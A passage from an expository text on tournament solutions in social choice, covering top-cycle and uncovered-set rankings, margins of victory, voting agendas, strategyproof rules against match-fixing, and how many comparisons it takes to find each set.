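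No finer ranking has this property. In any division of the contestants into ranked groups that no result contradicts, the first group beats everyone below it, so it is a dominant set. The same is true of the first two groups together, the first three, and so on. A dominant set cannot contain only part of a tier, because the members of a tier all reach one another through chains of wins. Each group must therefore consist of one or more whole tiers.

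These tiers are the strongly connected components of the tournament, so linear-time algorithms for finding components produce the entire ranking at once. The Copeland scores also determine the tiers, because a tier ends wherever the running total of the sorted scores equals the dominant-set total. When we used these totals to find the top cycle, they first matched at five contestants. They match again at six, where both are 15.

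The drawback is that the ranking can be coarse. In a 20-team league where the better team wins 70% of the time, this method would almost always put every team into a single tier.

### Tiers from the uncovered set

The uncovered set usually gives more tiers, but some results contradict them. E is below B in the example, although E beat B.

If X covers Y, the ranking places X strictly above Y. X still covers Y after other contestants leave, so the rule cannot choose Y while X remains. Each contestant outside the first tier also lost to at least one member of every higher tier, because some member of that tier covered it among the contestants then remaining.

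Bouyssou mentions waiting lists as a use for such rankings, since candidates for a position may withdraw. If the whole first tier withdraws, the rest of the ranking stays the same, because the procedure removes that tier before ranking the others. But suppose only A withdraws from the example. C then covers D, E becomes uncovered because only A covered it, and the tiers become {B, C, E}, {D} and {F}. D is now ranked below E, even though D beat E. With top-cycle tiers, a withdrawal can split a tier but cannot reverse the order of two contestants.

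### When winning costs a place

A ranking method is *monotonic* if an alternative that turns a loss into a win stays ahead of those it was ahead of and at least level with those it was level with. The uncovered set is monotonic as a rule for choosing, but the ranking built from it is not, as Bouyssou shows with an example of seven alternatives.

| Alternative | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, d, e, f, g |
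| b | c, d, e, f, g |
| c | a, e, f, g |
| d | c, e |
| e | f |
| f | d, g |
| g | d, e |

- The first tier is {a, b, c}. These three form a cycle, b covers d, and a covers e, f and g.
- Among d, e, f and g, d beats only e. Since g beats both d and e, it covers d. The other three form a cycle, so the second tier is {e, f, g} and the third is {d}.
- Now suppose e had beaten b. Then b no longer covers d, because d has a win over e that b lacks. Nobody else can cover d either, since b is the only other alternative that beats c. So d joins the first tier.
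- The extra win does not lift e, because a still covers it: a beats e, b and f. The new tiers are {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g}.

So e started ahead of d, gained a win, and finished behind d. The win over b removed the only obstacle to d, who had already beaten e. In a competition with prizes for places, e would do better to lose to b on purpose.

Bouyssou proved that an improving alternative can never fall behind in this way when there are five or fewer alternatives. With more alternatives, other choice rules can share this fault with the uncovered set. The same example works for the Banks set. Bouyssou gives other examples for repeated Copeland, which removes the highest scorers and recounts the wins among the rest, and for the rule that chooses every alternative that comes first in some order contradicting the fewest results.

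The problem comes largely from the procedure itself, because each tier is based on fewer results than the one before. In Bouyssou's example for repeated Copeland, one alternative beats four opponents in the full field but is placed in the fifth of six tiers, because the procedure has already removed three of the opponents it beat. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) examines the equivalent procedure for ballots, which in each round gives the next place to the candidate with the most points and deletes that candidate from every ballot.

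### What survives

Top-cycle tiers are fully monotonic. Suppose X improves. If X was in a higher tier than Y, no chain of wins led from Y to X. Extra wins for X cannot create one, because a shortest chain ending at X uses no win by X, so X stays above Y. If X and Y shared a tier, some chain of wins led from X to Y. A shortest such chain uses none of X's former losses, so it still exists and Y cannot be above X.

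Rankings built from the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set have a weaker guarantee. An alternative that improves may become tied with one it was ranked above, but no alternative that it was ranked above or level with can overtake it. Bouyssou proves this for every monotonic rule whose choice stays the same when unchosen alternatives are removed, a condition the uncovered set fails. The proof compares the procedure's steps on the old and new results.

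- As long as the rule leaves X out in both runs, removing X would not change either choice. The other alternatives have the same results in both runs, so the tiers are the same.
- The rule is monotonic, so it cannot choose X in the old run while leaving it out of the new one at the same stage. X therefore enters its tier no later than before.
- Everyone whom X was level with or ahead of is still in the field at that point, so none of them can be in a higher tier than X.

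The running example shows why it is hard for a better rule within the uncovered set to avoid even the lost leads. If B had beaten A, E could have reached A in two wins, because E beat B. A through E would then all be uncovered, and B would have lost its lead over E by beating A, the strongest contestant in the field.

Bouyssou proved that the same problem affects every monotonic tournament solution that always chooses from the uncovered set and has the weak superset property, meaning that removing unchosen alternatives never adds any to the choice. The ranking built from such a solution is not monotonic. His published proof was imprecise, and Bouyssou (2006) replaced it with a more direct one that uses five alternatives: a beats d and e; b beats a; c beats a and b; d beats b, c and e; and e beats b and c.

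- Here c covers b and d covers e, so the rule can choose only from a, c and d.
- Those three form a cycle, so if nobody else were in the field, the rule would have to choose them all. By the weak superset property, removing b and e cannot have added any of the three. The rule must therefore choose all of them from the full field as well, leaving b in a lower tier.
- Now let a beat c. This time d covers both c and e, while a, b and d form a cycle, so by the same argument the rule chooses exactly a, b and d.

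Only a has improved, yet b has caught up with it. The uncovered set, the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set and the Banks set all meet the theorem's conditions, so anyone who wants tiers that always respond properly to a win must use a coarser rule or give up one of the conditions. Losing a lead seems a much smaller fault than the one in the seven-alternative example, because the contestant that improves is still level with its rival.

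### The margin of victory

Another way to get a ranking is to apply the rule once and measure how secure each contestant's position is. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) defines a chosen contestant's *margin of victory* as the smallest number of reversed results that would remove it from the chosen set. For a contestant outside the set, the margin is the negative of the smallest number of reversals that would bring it in.

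Take A first. It reaches every other contestant by two chains that share no game.

| To reach | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| B | directly | through E |
| C | directly | through B |
| D | through B | through C |
| E | directly | through C |
| F | directly | through B |

One reversal can break only one chain in each row, and the remaining chains have at most two wins, so A would stay in both sets. Two reversals are enough to remove A, because B lost only to A and E and would be the Condorcet winner if it had won both games. A's margin is therefore 2 for both sets.

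E is in the top cycle only because it beat B. If B had won that game, E would have beaten only F, who beat nobody, so E's margin for the top cycle is 1. E is outside the uncovered set, but a win over D would have brought it in, so its margin there is −1.

| Contestant | Margin for the top cycle | Margin for the uncovered set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | −1 |
| F | −1 | −2 |

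B, C and D have a margin of 1 because reversing D's win over A would make A the Condorcet winner. F could enter the top cycle just by beating A. It needs two wins to enter the uncovered set, for instance over A and D, because no single contestant beat all the others.

A contestant outside the top cycle has a margin of −1, since one win over the right opponent connects it to everybody. For the uncovered set the margin can be lower, but with n contestants it is never below −⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉. This is because an excluded contestant can reach at least half of the others by beating whoever has the most wins, then repeat this among those it cannot yet reach. A contestant in either set has a margin of at most half the number of contestants.

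Margins for chosen contestants are easy to compute. Brill and colleagues show that the margin is the smallest number of games whose deletion breaks every permitted chain from the contestant to at least one opponent, and finding it is a standard network flow problem. They also show that computing the margin for a contestant outside the uncovered set is at least as hard as finding the smallest group such that everyone outside the group lost to a member. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem.

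In a later paper, Brill and colleagues proved that if X covers Y, X's margin is at least as high as Y's for both sets. An extra win also never lowers a contestant's own margin, but it can raise other contestants' margins, so the ranking by margins need not be monotonic. When B beats A in the example, E's margin for the uncovered set goes from −1 to 1.

The same paper compares margins with win totals. For the top cycle, an alternative with at least as many wins as another always has at least as high a margin, so ranking by margin gives the Copeland order with some places merged. For the uncovered set, an alternative with fewer wins can have a higher margin. In one tournament of nine, an alternative with four wins has a margin of 1 because it can reach a certain rival in only one way, while another with three wins has a margin of 2.

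### How finely margins separate contestants

Brill and colleagues tested this on random tournaments of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 alternatives, with 100 tournaments for each size and model. In two of their six models, a coin flip decided each game, with the coin either fair or biased towards a fixed order. In the other four, 51 simulated voters decided each pair by majority. Depending on the model, the voters chose at random among all rankings, tended to copy one another's rankings, reported a shared ranking with errors, or made independent errors on each pair.

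For the uncovered set, the number of alternatives sharing the highest margin hardly changed as more alternatives were added. It averaged about 2 in the models where each pair had its own coin toss or error, and about 1.4 in the three models where every voter had a consistent ranking. Choosing the alternatives with the highest margin is almost as selective as choosing the Copeland winners.

For the top cycle, the number of alternatives with the highest margin grew with the size of the field and averaged slightly less than half of the chosen set. In about 73% of tournaments a single alternative had the highest margin, and in the rest a large group usually shared it.

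A theorem in the same paper explains why, at least for fair coins. In a large field, a contestant's margin for the top cycle is almost certainly the smaller of two numbers, its own wins and the fewest losses that any other contestant has. This happens to hold in the running example too. A has four wins, and B, C and D have two losses each, so A's margin is 2. The other members of the top cycle have a margin of 1 because A has only one loss. In general, when one contestant has the most wins, its number of losses limits everyone else's margin but not its own. If several tie for the most wins, the limit applies to them too, and many contestants share the top margin.

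Margins are less useful for ranking the rest of the field. They took noticeably fewer distinct values than Copeland scores did, and contestants outside the uncovered set mostly had margins of −1 or −2. When the uncovered set is small, as in the models closest to elections, margins put nearly everyone into a couple of large groups.

Counting reversals also treats narrow and lopsided results as equally hard to overturn. The original definition allows some reversals to count for more than others, and *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) develops a version for rules that use the size of each majority.

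### Tiers beside full orders

The *Kemeny* rule finds the order that disagrees least with the voters' ballots, counting one disagreement each time a voter ranks a pair the other way. If all the majorities are the same size, this is the order that contradicts the fewest majority results. In the example, that is the alphabetical order, which contradicts two.

No other order does as well. The example contains four cycles of three: A, B, D; A, C, D; B, C, E; and B, D, E. The only way to break all four by removing two results is to remove D's win over A and E's win over B. Only the alphabetical order fits the results that remain.

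| Method | Ranking | Pairs left tied | Results contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-cycle tiers | {A, B, C, D, E}, F | 10 | 0 |
| Uncovered-set tiers | {A, B, C, D}, E, F | 6 | 1 |
| Top-cycle margins | A, {B, C, D, E}, F | 6 | 1 |
| Bipartisan-set tiers | {A, B, D}, C, E, F | 3 | 2 |
| Uncovered-set margins, Copeland, Bradley-Terry | A, {B, C, D}, E, F | 3 | 2 |
| Kemeny, equal majorities | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0 | 2 |

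Kemeny's order contradicts no more results than Copeland's, and it separates B, C and D in agreement with all three games between them. But it ranks A above D even though D beat A, and finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard even with four ballots.

Each full order in the table ranks higher top-cycle tiers above lower ones, and Kemeny's method always does this, whatever the size of the majorities. If an order puts a contestant from a lower tier above one from a higher tier, then somewhere in it a lower-tier contestant is directly above a higher-tier one. Swapping those two changes no other pair and agrees with more voters, so the original order cannot be a Kemeny order. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) credits this result to Michel Truchon.

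The uncovered set does not constrain Kemeny orders in the same way. Suppose E's win over B, B's over D and D's over A were landslides and all the other majorities were tiny. Every Kemeny order would then put E above A, although A covers E. Covering depends only on who beat whom, so someone who gives weight to the size of majorities may reasonably prefer the Kemeny order here.

The top-cycle tiers also appear in the Bradley-Terry model, though in a less convenient form. Butler and Whelan explain that the model can give every player a finite best-fitting strength only if no group won all its games against the rest. In a tournament, this means there must be a single top-cycle tier. If there are more, the fitted probability that a player in a higher tier beats one in a lower tier is 1, and the model can estimate strengths only within each tier. A common fix is to add one imaginary win and one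 imaginary loss against an average opponent for each player. This makes every strength finite, but the ratings no longer show where one tier ends and the next begins.

The ratings add a prediction for each game and a sense of distance between contestants. The tiers show that the order among their members is disputed, but they omit useful differences. For example, A and E share a top-cycle tier even though A covers E.

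Ranking rules also differ in how they respond when alternatives are removed. Bouyssou and Vincke's *Ranking alternatives on the basis of preference relations* compares Copeland scores, repeated Copeland and a rule that reduces to top-cycle tiers when there are no ties. Copeland scores are monotonic, but removing the leaders can reorder the rest. In the example, D is level with B and C, but falls one win behind them if A is removed. Repeated Copeland keeps the rest in the same order when the leaders are removed, but it is not monotonic. The top-cycle tiers have both properties.

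A method can also combine tiers with an order. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) grades firms using a version of Kemeny's criterion that allows a draw when a pair is close. When no ordering is possible within the top cycle, all the firms in it receive the same grade.

Ties can also come from too little data rather than from a cycle. In *Learning when to rank*, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) object that methods like Bradley-Terry give each contestant its own score even when there are too few games to tell two contestants apart. Their method fits the same model but lets contestants have equal strengths, and gives them different ones only when the evidence justifies it. Applied to hiring between American computer science departments, it found a small elite group whose members the data could not meaningfully separate.

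More games may well split a tier whose members the data could not separate, but in a top-cycle tier, if D really does beat A more often than not, more games will only confirm the cycle.

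## How can a single winner be drawn from each set?

A committee has to adopt one proposal and a league has to name one champion, even when the results leave several contenders. Committees usually choose by voting in a set order, called an *agenda*. Under one of the two best-known kinds of agenda, the winner comes from the top cycle, and under the other it comes from a part of the uncovered set.

### Voting in order

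Under the *successive agenda*, the committee accepts or rejects the proposals one at a time. Voting stops at the first proposal that a majority accepts, and if the committee rejects all the others, the last one wins by default. Under the *amendment agenda*, the committee votes between the first two proposals, then between the winner and the third, and so on. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) associates the amendment procedure with Anglo-Saxon and Scandinavian legislatures and the successive procedure with continental Europe.

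Suppose A, B, D and E from the running example are proposals, and a majority prefers one to another whenever the first beat the second in that example. The voters know everyone's preferences and think ahead, so we work backwards from the last vote. Here is the successive agenda in the order E, B, D, A.

| Vote on | Outcome if it passes | Outcome if it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (third vote) | D | A | passes, since D beats A |
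| B (second vote) | B | D | passes, since B beats D |
| E (first vote) | E | B | passes, since E beats B |

The committee adopts E at the first vote. Most voters like A better than E, but rejecting E would bring them B.

As we work backwards through the list, each proposal replaces the expected outcome if it beats it. The final winner therefore has a chain of wins to every other proposal, so it is in the top cycle. Any member of the top cycle can win. A single cycle of wins runs through all the members, so the chair can list them in that order, starting with the chair's favourite, and put the outsiders last. Each member then beats the next and replaces it as the expected outcome, until the favourite wins.

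Now take the amendment agenda in the order A, D, B, E.

| Vote | Outcome if the first wins | Outcome if the second wins | Who wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or E (last vote) | A | E | A |
| D or E (last vote) | D | E | D |
| B or E (last vote) | B | E | E |
| A or B (second vote) | A | E | A |
| D or B (second vote) | D | E | D |
| A or D (first vote) | A | D | D |

D wins. A majority prefers B to D, but B would later lose to E, so enough of those voters back D to defeat B. If voters always supported the proposal they preferred, they would choose D, then B, then E in successive votes.

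The quick method that finds one member of the Banks set also finds the winner without the table. It goes through the list from last to first, keeping each proposal that beats everything kept so far, and the last one kept wins. Here it keeps E, rejects B, keeps D and rejects A, so D wins. A proposal that loses to a kept one cannot win, and far-sighted voters therefore treat a vote for it as a vote for whatever would replace it.

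Jeffrey Banks proved in 1985 that the alternatives the amendment agenda can elect, across all orders of business, are exactly the members of the Banks set. Each member heads a cycle-free group that no other alternative can join without creating a cycle. To elect a given member, the chair lists all the other alternatives first and then its group, ranked from top to bottom. No alternative outside the group beats everything in it, so the shortcut keeps only the group.

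A covered proposal cannot win this way. If Y covers X, Y could be added at the top of any cycle-free group that X heads, so the Banks set lies inside the uncovered set. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven alternatives in which the Banks set is smaller. Alternative d loses to a, b and c but beats e, f and g, which beat a, b and c respectively, so d is uncovered. But e, f and g form a cycle, so a cycle-free group headed by d can include at most two of them. One of a, b and c always beats every member of such a group, so no amendment agenda elects d.

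### What the chair can get away with

A Condorcet winner wins under either procedure, whatever the order, so the chair has power only when there is a cycle. A chair who favours E can elect it under the successive procedure, even with all six contestants on the list, by putting C and F at the end. Under the amendment procedure, no order elects E. The Banks set lies inside the top cycle, so any contestant the chair can elect under the amendment procedure can also win under the successive procedure. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) traces this comparison to work by Black and Miller.

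With far-sighted voters, the last proposal wins only if it beats all the others. Under the amendment procedure, voters who don't look ahead reverse this, so the first proposal must beat all the others to win. These voters go through the same contests as the backward calculation for the successive agenda, but in the opposite order, so they can elect anything in the top cycle. The amendment procedure is therefore a safeguard only if voters think ahead, and the theory assumes they know everyone's preferences exactly, which is a demanding assumption outside a small committee.

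It also assumes that the chair fixes the order in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) gives an example in which a chair who does this can get no better than her favourite uncovered policy when voters are far-sighted. If she can instead choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, she gets the policy she could have had from short-sighted voters.

Other agendas can draw winners from other sets. A 2013 theorem by Horan shows that an agenda exists whose possible winners are exactly the members of the uncovered set, but the proof does not construct it. No agenda always elects a Copeland winner. Some guarantee a winner with at least two thirds of the highest Copeland score, and none guarantees much more than three quarters.

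### Elections that start from the top cycle

Public elections need one ballot, not a series of votes. Ranked Pairs and Schulze stay inside the top cycle by using majority sizes, but another approach cuts the field to the top cycle first and then applies a different kind of rule. Tideman's alternative method, named after the economist Nicolaus Tideman, repeats two steps until one candidate is left:

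1. Remove every candidate outside the top cycle of those remaining.
2. If more than one is left, remove the candidate whom the fewest voters rank first among those remaining.

In Condorcet's 60-voter example, all three candidates are in the top cycle. R has the fewest first-place votes, 18, so R is eliminated, and P then beats Q by 33 to 27. Condorcet's own remedy elected Q.

The reason for combining the steps is that each makes up for a weakness in the other. A majority never has a reason to block a Condorcet winner in favour of one particular rival, because a majority that preferred the rival would already have made it win. A minority can still try *burial*, which means ranking a strong opponent below a weak one to create a false cycle. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

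- 40 rank Y first, then X, then Z.
- 35 rank X first, then Y, then Z.
- 25 rank Z first, then X, then Y.

X is the Condorcet winner. If Y's supporters bury X by ranking X last, Z beats X by 65 to 35, which creates a cycle. Accepting the majorities from largest to smallest would then elect Y, so the lie would work. Tideman's method removes Z, who has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 60 to 40. Burial doesn't change who has the most first places.

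This protection is incomplete. If the three groups instead have 40, 15 and 45 voters, X is still the Condorcet winner, but few voters rank X first. The same burial by Y's supporters now creates a cycle, X is eliminated first, and Y beats Z by 55 to 45. Burial can therefore still defeat a compromise candidate whom many voters rank second.

Adding a candidate who loses to everyone in the top cycle never changes the winner, because the first step removes that candidate. But the method is not monotonic, a fault it shares with other rules that eliminate candidates based on first-place votes. The first step can also use the uncovered set instead of the top cycle.

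### Contestants who throw matches

In sport, a team can decide the result of a match by losing on purpose, whereas a voter who misreports preferences has only a tiny influence on each contest. Four badminton pairs were disqualified from the 2012 Olympics for trying to lose group matches to get an easier draw. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany beat Austria by a score that sent both teams through and eliminated Algeria. Two teams may also have an ordinary reason to cooperate, such as a shared sponsor, which *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) describes as a motive in eSports.

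Researchers study rules that give each contestant a probability of winning after every pair has played. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) compares three standards of fairness. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if a Condorcet winner always wins, *top-cycle consistent* if nobody outside the top cycle can win, and *cover consistent* if no covered contestant can win. Each standard is stricter than the one before, because the uncovered set lies inside the top cycle and both contain only the Condorcet winner when there is one.

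Under a monotonic rule, a contestant acting alone never benefits from throwing a match, but two contestants may benefit by reversing the result between them. A pair's *gain* is the resulting increase in the probability that one of them wins the title. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) proved in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* that under every Condorcet-consistent rule, some pair can gain at least one third.

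Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. Each contestant belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' chances of winning add up to 2, and some pair has a chance of at most 2/3. Any pair can create a Condorcet winner by reversing the result of its match. If P lets Q win, for example, Q has beaten both opponents and is certain of the title. The pair with a chance of at most 2/3 can therefore gain at least 1/3. The same holds in a larger field if these three beat everyone else.

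The obvious ways to draw a winner do much worse. In the field of 100 players where player 100's win over player 1 is the only upset, a uniform draw from the top cycle, which contains everyone, gives those two a combined chance of 2%. If player 100 throws their match, player 1 is certain to win, and the pair gains 98 percentage points. A uniform draw from the uncovered set would work better here, since that set has only three members. But if the results among players 2 to 99 make them all kings, everyone is uncovered and the gain is again 98 points. The Copeland rule is just as bad when all players have equal numbers of wins, because any two can make one of them the sole leader by fixing their match.

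Three rules keep every pair's gain to one third, the best possible. All of them use randomness to decide which results count:

| Rule | How it works | Who can win |
|---|---|---|
| Random single-elimination bracket | Draws a knockout bracket at random | Only members of the top cycle |
| Randomized Death Match | Picks two survivors at random, removes the loser, repeats | Only members of the top cycle |
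| Randomized King of the Hill | Picks a survivor at random, removes it and everyone it beat, repeats until someone beats all who remain | Exactly the Banks set |

Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues introduced the King of the Hill rule in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) because a covered team can win a knockout. In the running example, the covered team E has a 1 in 105 chance of winning a random bracket. E wins only if its half of the draw contains just F and two empty places, and D knocks out A in the other half before losing to B, whom E then beats in the final.

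King of the Hill never chooses a covered option. If X covers Y, the pick that removes X is either X itself or an option that beat X. Either one also beat Y, so Y cannot outlast X. In the example, A wins with probability 7/15, D with 4/15, B with 3/15 and C with 1/15.

To see why no pair can gain more than a third, consider two teams, U and V, and follow the rule until it first picks one of them or a team that beat at least one of them. If no other remaining team beat U or V, one of them wins the title however their match went. Otherwise, the rule is equally likely to pick U, V, or any other remaining team that beat at least one of them, which gives at least three cases. Picking one of the other teams removes U or V or both, so their match never matters. Picking U makes the pair better off if V beat U, and picking V makes it better off if U beat V. Reversing the match can therefore help in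 only one of the cases.

These guarantees cover the worst case and assume that teams don't know the draw. Schneider and colleagues recommend announcing a knockout bracket as late as possible, because teams that know it may gain up to three times as much by fixing a match. An organiser who can choose the bracket has much the same power as the committee chair. Suksompong, in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, reports that an uncovered player who beats at least half the players in the field can win under some bracket. A player who can reach some opponent only through a chain of three wins may have no winning bracket, even with only two losses.

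### Larger coalitions and reluctant partners

If k teams collude, the three-cycle argument extends to a circle of 2k − 1 teams in which each beats the next k − 1. Some k neighbours have a combined chance of winning of at most k/(2k − 1), and they can fix their matches so that one of them is undefeated and so certain to win. Their gain is at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 2/5 for three teams and approaches 1/2 for large k. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule achieves this bound. Schvartzman and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that no Condorcet-consistent rule limits every coalition's gain to 1/2. Their proof requires a coalition of 939 teams in a field of 1,878, so it has little bearing on real leagues.

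They also found a rule that limits the gain of a coalition of any size to 2/3. When there is no Condorcet winner, it uses the maximal lottery with probability 2/3 and a uniform draw with probability 1/3. Under a maximal lottery, any contestant together with everyone who beat it has at least half the probability, since otherwise that contestant would beat the lottery on average. A coalition that can create a Condorcet winner therefore starts with a chance of at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so it can gain at most 2/3. A coalition that does not create one can gain only through the maximal lottery, which the rule uses with probability 2/3. The rule is not monotonic, so a single contestant may do better by deliberately losing a match. For coalitions of up to three, *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) gives a monotonic rule with a limit of 1/2,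 and nobody has closed the gap between that and 2/5.

So far we have assumed that a team that throws a match cares as much about its partner's chances as about its own. Pennock and his co-authors proposed a scale from this to complete selfishness, on which a team with selfishness λ throws a match only if the pair's gain is more than λ times what the team gives up. If D throws its match to A under King of the Hill, D's chance of winning falls by 4/15 and A's rises by 8/15, so the pair gains 4/15. D would do it if λ were below 1.

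No Condorcet-consistent rule can deter all pairs when λ is below 1. In the three-cycle, let P, Q and R win with chances p, q and r. If P throws its match to Q, Q gains 1 − q and P loses p, so deterrence requires 1 − q ≤ (1 + λ)p. Adding the corresponding conditions for the other two pairs gives 2 ≤ 1 + λ. Pennock and his co-authors conjectured that λ = 1 is enough, and found such rules by computer for up to six teams.

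For larger fields, every rule they examined either needed λ to grow at least in proportion to the number of teams or failed for every λ. A team with almost no chance of being chosen gives up almost nothing by throwing a match. King of the Hill gives E no chance at all, so E loses nothing by throwing the match it would have won against B, which raises B's chance from 1/5 to 1/4. Denying covered teams any chance is fair, but it also makes it easier to persuade them to throw matches.

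Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, avoided this problem with a rule that rewards wins over strong opponents and works for λ = 11 with any number of teams. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, reduced λ to 2 by adding a bonus for beating a team that has lost only once. They also proved that Randomized Death Match never multiplies a pair's chance of winning by more than 3/2, which is the best possible bound because the three-cycle forces a rise from 2/3 to 1.

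The bonus has a strange effect in the field of 100 where player 100's win over player 1 is the only upset. Ding and colleagues' rule gives player 1 about a 43% chance of the title and player 100, who lost 98 of 99 games, about 20%. Player 100 would therefore give up a lot by throwing the game it won, but few leagues would accept these odds. A league could instead use King of the Hill, which gives player 1 a 98% chance in the same field, and rely on penalties to deter teams that have nothing to lose by throwing a game.

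## How many comparisons does it take to find each set?

The methods described so far need the result for every pair, which for 100 alternatives means 4,950 comparisons. Each one may be expensive. For example, finding out which of two drugs works better can take laboratory experiments and clinical trials (Dey 2016, *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*). How few comparisons do we need if we choose each pair after seeing the earlier results? We first assume that a single comparison settles a pair for good.

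We can find a Condorcet winner, if one exists, in at most 2n − ⌊log<sub>2</sub> n⌋ − 2 comparisons, or 192 for 100 alternatives. We first run a knockout with a balanced bracket, which takes n − 1 comparisons because each one eliminates one alternative. Only the winner of the knockout can be a Condorcet winner, so we then compare it with every alternative it has not yet faced. It has already faced at least ⌊log<sub>2</sub> n⌋ of them. Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan proved in 1997 that no method can guarantee a smaller total.

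### The whole set

Finding the whole top cycle or the whole uncovered set can require comparing about half of all the pairs, however cleverly we choose them. Dey's proofs use an adversary who makes up each result when we ask for it and only has to stay consistent with some tournament.

For the top cycle, suppose the field is split into two halves of h alternatives, each with a cycle running through all its members. Whenever we ask about a pair from different halves, the adversary says that the alternative from the upper half won. If the upper alternative wins every such pair, the top cycle is the upper half. But if one of these pairs is unchecked, the lower alternative may have won it, and then the top cycle is the entire field. We therefore have to check all h² pairs between the halves. With 100 alternatives, that is 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

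For the uncovered set, suppose X loses to a group S of h alternatives and beats a group T of h others. X is uncovered exactly when every member of S loses to some member of T. The adversary lets each member of S beat every opponent in T except the last one it is compared with. If any pair between S and T is unchecked, the member of S in that pair might still beat all of T and so cover X. Deciding whether X is uncovered therefore takes all h² comparisons between S and T.

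Choosing pairs at random doesn't avoid the problem, since one decisive result is still hidden among h² others. A later version by Dey and Arnab Maiti extends the bounds to randomized methods. Finding the Copeland winners can take even more comparisons. If everybody has the same number of wins, everybody is a Copeland winner, and any unchecked result could break the tie, so we have to check every pair.

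These are worst cases, and they take many comparisons because we have to prove that somebody is out. To show that the top cycle has k members, we must see each of them beat all n − k outsiders. But n results are enough to show that it contains everybody, if they happen to form a cycle through all n.

### When the top cycle is small

Dey also gives an algorithm for a field whose top cycle is known to have at most k members. Members lose only to other members, so each has at most k − 1 losses.

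1. Take any 2k alternatives and compare every pair. They average k − ½ losses each, so at least one has k or more and cannot be a member.
2. Discard that one, bring in a newcomer, and compare it with the 2k − 1 that remain.
3. Repeat until there are no newcomers, then discard once more.

The 2k − 1 alternatives left at the end include the whole top cycle, and we know all the results between them, so we can find both sets without further comparisons.

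Dey runs many such groups in parallel and bounds the number of comparisons by a multiple of nk + n log n/|log(1 − 1/k)|. With a single group, each newcomer takes 2k − 1 comparisons, for a total of (2k − 1)(n − k). For 100 alternatives and a top cycle of at most three, that is 485 comparisons, about a tenth of the pairs. The user has to supply k, and if the top cycle has more than k members, the algorithm may discard some of them without any sign that it has done so.

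### Finding just one uncovered alternative

A committee that needs only one defensible winner can use far fewer comparisons with the Randomized King of the Hill rule, described earlier as a way to deter match-fixing. Each round compares a randomly picked alternative V with the others still in the field and keeps only those that beat it. The winner is in the uncovered set no matter how V is picked.

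On average, a randomly picked alternative loses to half of the others, so the field halves each round. The expected total is at most 2(n − 1) comparisons whatever the results are, which is under 200 for 100 alternatives. In the six-contestant example, suppose the first pick is E. Five comparisons show that A, C and D beat it. If the next pick is C, two more show that it beats D and loses to A. Only A is left, after seven of the fifteen possible comparisons.

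*Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament* (Mande, Paraashar and Saurabh, 2023) analyses a close relative of this rule and shows that it needs at most a constant multiple of n log log n comparisons. *On the communication complexity of finding a king in a tournament* (Mande, Paraashar and colleagues, 2024) lowers the bound to order n. No method can do better than order n, because the only uncovered alternative may be a Condorcet winner, which could be any of the n alternatives.

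We can also find the whole top cycle, without knowing its size, by starting from an uncovered alternative and repeatedly adding every alternative that beats a member. This compares only pairs that include a member of the top cycle. With 100 alternatives and a top cycle of ten, that is 945 pairs, in addition to the fewer than 200 comparisons we expect to need for finding the uncovered alternative. Any method must compare 900 of the 945 pairs, because they show that every member beats every outsider.

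### Without randomness

If the method can't use random choices, an adversary can make each V lose to nearly every other alternative, so that each round removes almost none. Shen, Sheng and Wu avoided this in 2003 by comparing all pairs in a group of about √n alternatives and using the one with the most wins as V. This V beats at least about half of its group, so each round removes at least about √n/2 alternatives. A round takes about 1.5n comparisons and there are at most about 2√n rounds, so the total is of order n<sup>3/2</sup>.

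They also proved that every deterministic method needs at least on the order of n<sup>4/3</sup> comparisons. For 10,000 alternatives, ignoring constant factors, the upper bound is a million comparisons and the lower bound is about 215,000, out of 50 million pairs. According to *A King for Almost Everyone*, nobody had improved either bound as of November 2026.

A weaker goal is to find an alternative that reaches *most* of the others within two wins. Biswas and colleagues showed in 2022 how to reach half of them with order n<sup>4/3</sup> comparisons. Their method divides the alternatives into blocks of about n<sup>1/3</sup>, each with a representative that beat all the others in its block, and then compares every pair of representatives. At least one representative beat half or more of the others, so it reaches everything in their blocks within two wins. *When you come at the king you best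 not miss* (Lachish, Reidl and Trehan, 2022) raised the share to ½ + 2/17, about 62%, with nearly the same number of comparisons.

*A King for Almost Everyone* achieves any fixed share below 100%, again with order n<sup>4/3</sup> comparisons, and shows that this order is the best possible. The algorithm first compares a fixed list of at most n<sup>4/3</sup> pairs, spread evenly enough that any two large groups of alternatives have about the expected number of pairs between them. It uses the results to choose about n<sup>2/3</sup> alternatives, then compares all of those with one another, which is certain to reveal a suitable one. If finding an uncovered alternative takes more than order n<sup>4/3</sup> comparisons, the extra ones must be needed to extend the guarantee from almost all alternatives to all of them.

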